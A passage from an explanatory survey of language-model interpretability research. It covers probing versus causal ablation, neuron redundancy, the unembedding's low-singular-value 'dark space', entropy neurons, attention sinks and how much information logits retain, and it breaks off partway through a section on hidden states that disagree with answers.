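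Comparing a chosen direction with random ones is a weak test, though. In a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, a random vector has on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length along any given direction, so it almost always has little overlap with the few directions that matter for an answer. If changing the hidden state along the chosen direction affects the output more than random changes do, that shows the choice of direction matters, but the researcher may still have described the direction incorrectly.

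A stricter test disables two parts of the network that matter for different things and compares the effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that contributed most to language tasks and the 5% that contributed most to physical reasoning. It set each group to zero in turn and asked the model how heat ages a rubber band. Without the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, and without the physical-reasoning neurons it did the reverse. General damage should have harmed both grammar and physics in each case, although this demonstration used only one question.

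Researchers also have to check that the text stays coherent, because a model that produces gibberish will get every question wrong. The *Neuron Persona Library* started at the strongest setting, tried up to three weaker ones when a reply was incoherent, and kept the coherent reply from the strongest setting. Under strong pushes, about a third of the coherent replies still changed when only the batch changed, because of the same rounding effect that made a Qwen model give 80 different accounts of Richard Feynman. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 rerun in three batch layouts reproduced.

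### Decodable but not used

Between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in hidden states, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. This did not show whether models used the information. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested this with amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has identified and measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), that a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the property is for the task.

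Removing information from a hidden state shows whether the model uses it only if the removal is complete and selective. If two directions in a hidden state encode whether a noun is plural, the model may still choose the correct verb forms after one is removed, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the information. Removing too many directions causes the opposite error, because it also removes unrelated information whose loss changes the output.

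Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token in layer 20. A probe consisting of a single direction, w, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then broke the hidden state down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained tool that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of directions called features:

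h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_k d_k.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is how strongly the feature is active on this prompt. There were 16,384 features, with only a few active at a time. Substituting the sum into the probe's score gives

w · h ≈ f_1 (w · d_1) + f_2 (w · d_2) + … + f_k (w · d_k),

so |w · d_i| measures how much the probe's score would change if feature i became one unit more active. They ranked the features by this alignment with the probe. For a second ranking, they computed how sensitive the model's margin between "True" and "False" was to each feature, using the average size of the gradient.

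Of the 100 features that ranked highest for the probe, 12 were also among the 100 that ranked highest for the model. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 did not rank high for the model. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

To see which features affected the answers, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted f_i d_i for every feature in a chosen set. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. Removing 54 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 54 random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller with 23 features in each set. Averaged over five repetitions, removing the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for the random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

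A further comparison, with 16 features in each set, helps explain the difference:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with w · d = 2 that is almost never active adds almost nothing to the probe's score, while one with w · d = 0.5 and an activity of 10 adds 5. The method in the first row takes activity into account, and it flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. So the model uses the direction that the probe found, but the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify which features matter.

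Even the features that a probe relies on can be arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights, all of which were at least 98% accurate on their training data. The probe with the strongest penalty and the probe with no penalty shared only about four of their 30 most important features.

In a test with 800 statements, accuracy measured against the facts fell from 40% to 33% after the ablation, so the flipped answers were also not a return to honesty. 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The model had given only 90 "False" answers before the ablation, but a smaller share of them changed, 4% compared with 12% of the "True" answers. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", which is a narrower role than representing truth. These results come from one model, one layer, one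 SAE and one kind of question, and the SAE missed about a fifth of the variation in the hidden states.

Causal influence can also differ between models that encode the same thing about equally well. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as Paris being part of France. For each larger category, they computed a direction from a linear approximation of how the model gets from "Paris" to "France". They counted the relation as decodable if the right category's direction matched the hidden state best. To test for influence, they gave the model "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the hidden states at "Paris" in every layer, added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table gives both success rates, decoding first:

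| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 69% / 14% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% | 90% / 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 53% / 12% | 88% / 64% | 96% / 52% | 75% / 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 62% / 19% | 92% / 46% | 98% / 52% | 81% / 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 58% / 12% | 85% / 25% | 90% / 46% | 80% / 12% |

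In Qwen3 14B, an organism's category could be decoded from the hidden states in 80% of cases, but steering worked in only 12%. In Llama 3.2 3B, decoding worked in 90% of cases and steering in 65%.

Where steering works, its success depends on the direction used. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded in 56% of cases on average, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. But the test is lenient, because the new category only has to rank above the old one. The new category ranked first among all the answer choices in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the intervention.

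A model's output can depend on information about these categories even when steering has a low success rate. Sakata and colleagues used only relations that the models had already answered correctly, so something in the hidden states must have led to the right answers. The success rate also depends heavily on the method used to find the directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions from a standard linear classifier succeeded in 35% of cases, compared with 16% for directions from simple averages of hidden states. A better method might therefore find directions in Qwen3 14B that have more influence on its output.

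### Why removing a part may change nothing

An ablation that barely changes the output is ambiguous for a similar reason. Suppose one component adds 3 to an answer's margin and a later component adds 1, for a total of 4. When a researcher removes the first component, the second receives a different residual stream and now adds 3.5. The margin falls by only 0.5, even though the removed component had been adding 3.

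| What the researcher removes | Margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The first component | 3.5 |
| The first, with the second held at its original value | 1 |
| The second component | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

The first component contributes 3 in the ordinary run, yet the model can do almost as well without it. An ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without the component, while an ablation that holds the later component fixed measures how much the first one was contributing. Removing only the first component lowers the margin by 0.5, and removing only the later one lowers it by 1, so adding these effects accounts for only 1.5 of the 4.

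The final normalisation can produce some compensation by itself. Suppose the last layer's vector has two perpendicular parts, with lengths of 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Removing the shorter part leaves a vector of length 4. After normalisation, the remaining part is 25% larger than it was with both parts present, and so is its contribution to the logits.

Several components may also do the same job without adjusting to one another. If six neurons each add 1 to a margin, removing one leaves 5, and the answer stays the same. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of neurons that mostly work like this. Removing any one neuron barely affected the prediction, but removing several at once could disrupt it substantially. In one example, the model gave "distributed" a probability close to 1 after "two independent normally".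 Removing eight neurons that detect the ending "-ly", all in the first two layers, gave "variables" a probability close to 1 instead.

Another group studied six neurons, spread over six layers, that affected predictions on prompts involving the article "an". Removing them changed the predictions about as much as removing all 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers except four that were always on. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When the group kept only the six neurons and the four always-on ones, the prediction stayed the same on most of these prompts. Removing nearly all the neurons in these layers therefore has a large effect, but a researcher could not infer from it that most of those neurons contributed.

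Skipping a whole layer raises the same problems. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, software can skip layer ℓ by setting its attention and feed-forward updates to zero, so that

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1).

When researchers skip a layer, the next layer receives the previous layer's vector and can still run. The logit lens is the extreme case, since it skips every remaining layer at once. If the answer stays the same after a skip, the skipped layer may have contributed nothing to it, or later layers may have compensated. To tell which happened, researchers would need to compare the later layers' updates with and without the skip, or skip several layers together.

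The effects of removing different features can also cancel out. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The last features they removed had been pushing the margin the other way, so removing them partly undid the earlier change. Testing only the full set would have underestimated the influence of the features within it. Measuring the effect only at the next token can also miss it if the hidden state contains information that the model doesn't use until several words later.

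### What single neurons add

The feed-forward stage is a convenient place to study these spread-out effects, because its update is a sum with one term per neuron:

(feed-forward update) = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n.

Each neuron's vector w_i is the same on every prompt, and only its activation a_i changes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap used this to reconsider the common complaint that each neuron responds to many unrelated inputs. They used the Jacobian lens to examine what neurons in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B add to the residual stream, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

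What activates a neuron can differ from what it adds. One neuron in layer 28 activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The name doesn't appear in an automatically written description of when the neuron activates. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

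Facts were spread over many more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Spreading a fact this way also weakens each neuron's correlation with the answer. If the margin is the sum of independent contributions with equal variance from 50 neurons, each neuron's correlation with the margin is only 1/√50, or about 0.14, even though the 50 neurons together determine it exactly.

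Removing a neuron may have little effect on a model's output even if amplifying the neuron has a large one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons' vectors steered models about as well as vectors trained for steering. This is consistent with the redundancy found by ablation, which tests whether the model needs a neuron's ordinary contribution. Steering instead tests whether a vector is sufficient to change the output at a chosen strength.

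Some links between hidden states and outputs depend on very few neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B, neurons that respond to the mention of one person, place or other named thing. Suppressing them made the model fail to recall facts about that entity, and activating a single one was often enough to steer the model towards those facts. This may be compatible with the findings on Llama, because a model has to recognise who or what a question is about before it can recall anything, and a few neurons could do that while many later ones supply the fact. The results may also differ because the studies used different models.

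Researchers have also estimated how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward blocks. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the blocks each token used, and the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, this rise would lower the geometric mean probability of the true next token by about 6%. The set of strong neurons changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are idle.

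The 7.8% figure also leaves out a block that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to their work, calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule when this block is counted. It also measures how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in three other families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

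These counts depend on keeping the neurons with the strongest activations, and fewer might be enough if they were chosen in a better way. The counts also apply to text in general, but a particular prediction may depend on very few neurons, as with the group of six for "an".

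## Parts of the hidden state that barely reach the output

Removing a neuron may change nothing because other neurons do the same job. A change to the hidden state can also have little effect if it lies in a direction that has almost no influence on the logits when the unembedding converts the last layer's vector into them. These directions are the obvious place to look for parts of the hidden state that are unrelated to the output, if there are any. Researchers have found that many of these directions do affect the output, often by routes that can't be found by examining the unembedding matrix alone.

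### Directions that the unembedding shrinks

The singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks directions by how strongly a matrix amplifies them. It rewrites the unembedding matrix as a sum,

W_U = σ_1 a_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_d a_d v_dᵀ,

where d is the length of the hidden state. The singular directions v_i are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Each a_i is a pattern of changes across the vocabulary, also of length one. The singular values σ_i are never negative and run from largest to smallest. If the normalised hidden state moves by one unit along v_i, the logits change by σ_i a_i, so σ_i is the total length of that change. If σ_i is exactly zero, no logit changes, and v_i belongs to the matrix's null space.

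In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, which maps the hidden state to logits, drop sharply around index 755 and are close to zero from there on. They define the effective null space as all combinations of the k directions with the smallest singular values, and set k to 12 for GPT-2 Small. The model's dimensions don't require a null space, because the hidden state has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so every direction could have its own effect on the logits.

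The boundary of the effective null space is less obvious in later models. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) assigned it 96 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 48 of 2,048 in Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5. For GPT-2 it used 40 dimensions instead of 12, so the size is partly a matter of judgement. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examined seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. The singular values declined smoothly into the smallest 5%, and only the Qwen models had a few close to zero. Some studies take the directions with the smallest 5% of singular values and call them the dark space, a name from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024).

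The training method may affect how small these singular values become. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training. The values were generally lower in the version with dropout, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest.

### A direction that changes only the confidence

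Suppose a model has a hidden state of three numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The unembedding's rows are (1, 0, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 0, 0) for "no", so the second and third numbers are in its null space. Before the unembedding, RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry.

For the hidden state (2, 0, 0), the root mean square is √(4/3), or about 1.15. The logits are therefore 1.73 and −1.73, and "yes" gets 97%. If the third number changes to 4, the root mean square rises to √(20/3), or about 2.58, and everything shrinks accordingly:

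| Third number | Root mean square | Logits for "yes" and "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.73 and −1.73 | 97% |
| 4 | 2.58 | 0.77 and −0.77 | 82% |
| 20 | 11.6 | 0.17 and −0.17 | 59% |

The third number affects only the model's confidence. However large it is, it can never make "no" the likelier answer. Changing it from 0 to 4 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to about 2.24.

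This can lower the loss. When "yes" is the correct next token, reducing its probability from 97% to 82% raises the loss by about 0.16 nats. When "no" is correct, the same change lowers the loss by about 1.75 nats. So the less confident prediction is better on average if "no" is correct more than about 8% of the time, and a model that could detect such cases could reduce its loss by making the third number larger in them.

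In this case, the third number affects the output only through the normalisation. A researcher who looked only at the unembedding would conclude that the number has no effect. Holding the root mean square at 1.15 while changing the number would appear to confirm this, because "yes" would stay at 97%. Comparing that result with an ordinary run, where the root mean square changes with the number, shows how much of the effect goes through the normalisation.

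### Neurons that regulate confidence

Stolfo and colleagues studied six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had large output vectors but little effect on the differences between logits. Weight decay penalises large vectors, so these neurons were unlikely to be useless. Their output vectors lay almost entirely in the effective null space.

The researchers set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the absolute change in the loss, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it fixed. The two measurements were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change how spread out the probabilities are.

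Similar neurons exist in other models, but their reliance on normalisation varies. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One of the six neurons was especially important for repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, the model could predict each token from the first, so its loss and entropy both fell. When the researchers stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong, as in the toy example.

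GPT-2 models can work almost as well without this mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced the varying divisor in every LayerNorm of four GPT-2 models with a fixed number, training the models a little further after each replacement. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected, because the length of the hidden state no longer affected the scale of the logits. On a filtered test set, the loss was 0.03 to 0.1 nats higher than that of the best comparison model.

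However, on an unfiltered test set, the largest model without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, even though its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of texts. Those texts contained tokens that were absent from the extra training data, so the missing confidence control may not be the only cause.

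Normalisation also complicates estimates of what other parts of a network contribute. A common method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding while keeping the original scale. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates for GPT-2 Small's attention heads with the actual effect of subtracting each head's output from the last layer's vector. The estimates were off by about half the average size of the effect.

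### Small changes in the logits can decide between likely words

A direction's singular value is also a poor guide to its direct effect on the model's predictions. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replaced the last hidden state's component in them with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. In all ten models, the logits moved less than they did under the random changes. But the KL divergence between the old and new predictions and the change in the loss were, on average, several times as large as under the random changes.

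This is possible because a singular value weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while the prediction depends mostly on a few likely tokens. Xu gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Suppose each has a probability of about 50%. Raising the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 increases the probability of "cup" to 88%, with a squared change in the logits of only 2. Raising the logit of one very unlikely token by 3 and lowering that of another by 3 gives a squared change of 18 but barely affects the prediction.

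The bottom directions contain a lot of what separates likely tokens from one another. Xu computed the difference between the unembedding rows of the two most probable tokens. A random vector would have about 5% of its squared length in the bottom 5% of directions, but this difference had several times that share. The share was also higher than for pairs of tokens that were similarly common overall, so the directions don't simply distinguish common tokens.

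The effect varies widely between texts, and a direction that is nearly irrelevant to one prediction can decide another. The bottom directions changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47–68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. There was little or no extra loss in texts where the bottom directions contained less than their 5% share of the difference between the top two tokens.

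Holding the normalisation's scale fixed did not remove the effect, so it is separate from the confidence mechanism. The effect may help explain why normalisation accounts for only 30–40% of the effect of entropy neurons in Pythia, where even the smallest singular values are not close to zero. GPT-2, which Xu did not test, may be different. Its dozen smallest singular values are so close to zero that those directions may have almost no direct effect, although the bottom 5% would include others with a larger effect.

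Xu also tested compressing an unembedding matrix by discarding the directions with the smallest singular values, which is standard because it changes the matrix least. In every model, discarding 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions this way raised the loss more than discarding the same number at random. Discarding the directions with the smallest expected effect on predictions instead avoided most of this increase.

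### Attention sinks

A component that the unembedding would ignore can still matter in a middle layer, because later attention heads and feed-forward stages can read it.

The best-known use of directions that the unembedding almost ignores is in attention sinks. An attention head's weights over positions must add up to 1, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. In that case, trained models put much of the weight on the first position, which often contains a marker for the beginning of the text. The head still copies something from that position into the current one. This should disturb the prediction as little as possible, so a vector in these directions is well suited to it.

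Cancedda found that an early feed-forward stage in LLaMA 2 13B adds such a vector at the first position. The vector is very long and lies almost entirely in the dark space. It persists through most of the network, and the last few layers erase it.

Removing the dark components from the hidden states raised the loss considerably. To find out which position was responsible, Cancedda swapped these components between texts instead. The swap changed them at every position except the first, where the hidden state depends only on the first token, which was the same in every text. With the components swapped, the loss no longer depended noticeably on the last 5% of directions, but removing the dark components from the first position alone did raise the loss. Cancedda concluded that attention sinks are the main function of the dark space.

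The model could lose many other directions as long as its sink remained intact. When Cancedda removed the quarter of directions just above the bottom 5% after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. Given a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the model wrote normally about the bears when 10% of the directions were removed after layer 3 but the dark directions were kept. When the dark ones were removed, it repeated fragments such as "the E, the S". Cancedda suggests that without a sink, attention heads copy too much from earlier words.

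### Relying on the prompt

The dark space also helps models copy repeated text, a function that Cancedda's swap test didn't reveal. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) left the first position unchanged and studied the bottom 5% of directions at every other position. They gave Qwen3-8B sequences of 64 random tokens followed by exact repeats, then swapped the dark components between sequences in four consecutive layers. Across a wide range of early and middle layers, this swap almost completely removed the model's ability to copy the sequence. As a control, they swapped components from the middle of the range of singular values, using enough directions to match the dark swap's damage on ordinary text. Copying remained largely intact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dark swap also damaged copying more than the control did, but the difference was smaller.

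Predictions on ordinary text stayed close to normal in most layers, which probably explains why Cancedda saw little effect. Average loss on ordinary text is a weak test of this function because the function matters most when the answer appears earlier in the prompt.

Kuleshova and colleagues then used passages that contradicted well-known facts, and measured how often the model found the passage's answer more probable than the one it had learned in training. For comparison, they asked factual questions without a passage and measured how often the model preferred the correct answer. This time they shuffled the dark components between positions within each prompt, in layers 20–23. The table gives the results with no change, with the dark components shuffled and with the middle ones shuffled:

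| Test | Qwen3-8B: none / dark / middle | Llama-3.1-8B: none / dark / middle |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory passages, NQ-Swap | 88% / 22% / 81% | 83% / 65% / 87% |
| Contradictory passages, ConflictQA | 98% / 54% / 99% | 96% / 92% / 96% |
| Facts about cities, no passage | 100% / 99% / 83% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Facts about sports, no passage | 95% / 93% / 81% | 95% / 94% / 95% |
| Facts about celebrities, no passage | 96% / 95% / 80% | 96% / 95% / 96% |

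In Qwen, shuffling the dark components greatly reduced the model's use of passages but barely affected factual recall. The control had nearly the opposite effect, so the result isn't just general damage to the model. Llama shows the same pattern much more weakly, and on ConflictQA the drop is only four percentage points.

The shuffle made the remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible one more probable by almost the same amount, which suggests that it made the passage harder to use without specifically favouring learned facts. In a separate test, increasing the dark component's share of the hidden state made both models follow the passage more often, and decreasing it made them follow it less. In Llama, increases beyond a certain point made the model follow the passage less again.

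This led to a score called the Dark Matter Ratio, which is the length of the hidden state's dark component divided by the length of the whole hidden state. When the dark space has 205 of 4,096 directions, a random vector would have a ratio of about 0.22. Kuleshova and colleagues used low ratios to detect claims that a source text didn't support. On question answering, the ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for two LLaMA 2 models. On summaries, its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 in three newer models. Using an equal number of directions from the middle of the range instead gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57 in the four cases they compared. The dark space therefore contains a signal about the use of context, but the signal is too weak to identify individual unsupported claims reliably.

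Entropy neurons appear to make a model less likely to copy false claims from its prompt. Tighidet and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where copying the prompt gives "Italy" and memory gives "France". After they set the entropy neurons of Phi-1.5 to their average activations, the model's answer about Kentucky's official language changed from "English" to "Japanese", the false claim in the prompt.

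Across five models, the ablation changed whether an answer came from the prompt, from memory or from neither in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. The clearest shifts were among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor memory. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of those switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. But only 0.5% of the answers from memory switched, slightly fewer than the 0.9% that switched when random neurons were ablated.

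The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the network. Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so they can act only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. By making the model less confident, they may sometimes change a close decision. Dark components in middle layers can affect later attention heads. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect this is how the components help the model retrieve information from the prompt, but have not traced the mechanism.

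### Directions with no known effect

In GPT-2 and similar models, at least one direction in the hidden state has no effect on the output. Every attention stage, every feed-forward stage and the unembedding begins with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change what these stages compute. Models that use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, have no such direction.

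Other parts of the hidden state may also barely reach the output, though this is less certain. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 40% of these features were strongly aligned with the ten smallest singular directions, compared with only 0.4% of all features.

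One pair of these features, which point in opposite directions, closely tracked the entropy of the model's output. Removing the pair's direction from the hidden state lowered the entropy, but by much less when the normalisation's scale was fixed, so the pair seems to represent the confidence mechanism. Removing some of the other aligned features barely changed the entropy, and their function is unknown. Sun and colleagues suggest that they may reflect attention sinks. If so, they would be leftovers from earlier layers, because layer 25 is the model's last and no attention head remains to use such a signal.

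Those features are the best candidates so far for content that varies but has little to do with the output. The evidence is incomplete because Sun and colleagues measured only the change in entropy. Xu's results show that a direction can have little effect on most predictions but, in a few, determine which of two likely words the model predicts.

### How much information the logits retain

Information can reach the logits even if it has almost no influence on which token the model chooses. If none of the singular values is exactly zero, the full list of logits, written as z, determines the normalised hidden state. Its component along v_i is

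(a_i · z) / σ_i.

Small singular values make this calculation sensitive to errors, but it is still possible. If σ_i is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in a_i · z becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered component. Normalisation has already removed the hidden state's length, but the unembedding need not destroy any other information. Most of the information is lost when someone looks at only a few logits or only the sampled word.

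In the Apple study *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in three models that process both images and text. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and made blurred or noisy copies of each. They asked the models questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and told them to reply in one word. They then trained probes to predict properties of the image from the hidden states, from the logits of the first word and from lens trajectories, which list the tuned lens's scores for a few tokens at every layer.

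The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were typical. The last column uses twice as many logits as the model has layers, so it contains as many numbers as the lens trajectory for "yes" and "no":

| Property of the image | Guessing | Best hidden state | Lens trajectory for "yes" and "no" | Final "yes" and "no" logits | Larger set of final logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level (squared error) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
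| Type of noise (accuracy) | 33% | 100% | 100% | 37% | 98% |
| Colour of the object in question (accuracy) | 12% | 85% | 62% | 14% | 85% |
| Size of the object in question (accuracy) | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% | 81% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 1.27 |

The "yes" and "no" logits mainly contain information about what changes the response. Heavy noise makes the models switch from "yes" to "no", so those logits contain some information about the noise level. Predicting the noise level from the two logits gives an error of 0.78, which means that they explain only about 22% of its variation, compared with about 99% for the hidden state. Fedzechkina and colleagues nevertheless describe the noise as highly predictable from the logits. The two logits contain almost no information about the object's colour.

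Probes can recover much more from a larger set of final logits. The set in the last column contains 66 to 82 logits, depending on the model, and in Qwen it predicts the object's colour as accurately as the best hidden state does. This accuracy could come partly from the question, since "Is there a blue sphere?" mentions the colour, so Fedzechkina and colleagues analysed mentioned and unmentioned properties separately. Probes predicted the mentioned properties better, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones well above chance, even from the 10 to 13 logits for spellings such as "Yes" and "NO".

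The pattern was the same in ordinary photographs. When the question was about something else, Qwen's hidden states predicted with 94% accuracy whether the photo contained a person. The "yes" and "no" logits were no better than guessing, at 50%. Accuracy rose to 73% with twice as many logits as the model has layers, and to 92% with thirteen times as many.

These properties are correlated with the output in the narrow sense that the scores of unlikely tokens vary with them, but they don't necessarily influence the answer. For example, the score of an unrelated word can depend slightly on the size of a sphere without that size changing how likely "yes" is relative to "no".

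The extra information matters for privacy because some companies let users see the 20 highest logits for each token. Probes given only those logits from Qwen still identified the object's colour in the computer-generated scenes 48% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. In tests on two of the properties, the probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and improved little beyond about 5,000. A user who sees only "yes" or "no" gets at most one bit from each reply, although sampling many replies to the same question would gradually reveal the probabilities.

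## When hidden states and answers disagree

Sometimes a probe predicts the right answer from a model's hidden states even though the model answers wrongly. The hidden states can still determine the output, because the probe and the model's later layers compute different functions of them. Suppose one number in a hidden state is +1 when a claim is true and −1 when it is false, and another is +2 when people commonly make the claim and −2 when they commonly deny it. Suppose also that the model answers "True" if the sum of the two numbers is positive and "False" if it is negative. For a true claim that people commonly deny, a probe that uses only the first number predicts "True", but the sum is −1, so the model answers "False".

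When a model's hidden states and answers disagree, researchers often say that the model "knows more than it says." They differ on how common this is, partly because they compare hidden states with different measures of the output's content.

### Decisions and correctness

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that if a model is about to refuse a question, its hidden states must encode that decision, because the model computes the refusal from them. A model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world as well as the answer. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. If the model learned the wrong name the same way it learns right ones, its hidden states may contain no sign of the error.

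The paper tests this with 784 factual questions and three small models. It compares each probe with the best of four predictors that use only features of the question, such as its words, topic and length. Before the first word of the reply, probes were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor at distinguishing upcoming refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, and 16.3 points more accurate in Gemma 2 2B. Probes were at most 3 points more accurate at predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, which is within the variation between test folds.

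Llama 3.2 3B doesn't fit this pattern. On two other sets of questions, its hidden states predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than features of the question did, and the probe kept about 81% of its advantage when applied to a different set without refitting. This may be because the developers of the Llama 3 models trained them to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. An estimate of its own correctness would help a model decide which questions to refuse. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training, but nobody has tested the explanation by comparing models that differ only in this training.

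A model's decision to refuse may still be incomplete when it starts writing. Shifting Qwen's hidden state made it begin every reply like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies continued as refusals, and the others answered the question.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model that gives a wrong answer might still recognise the right one. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and compute

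K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

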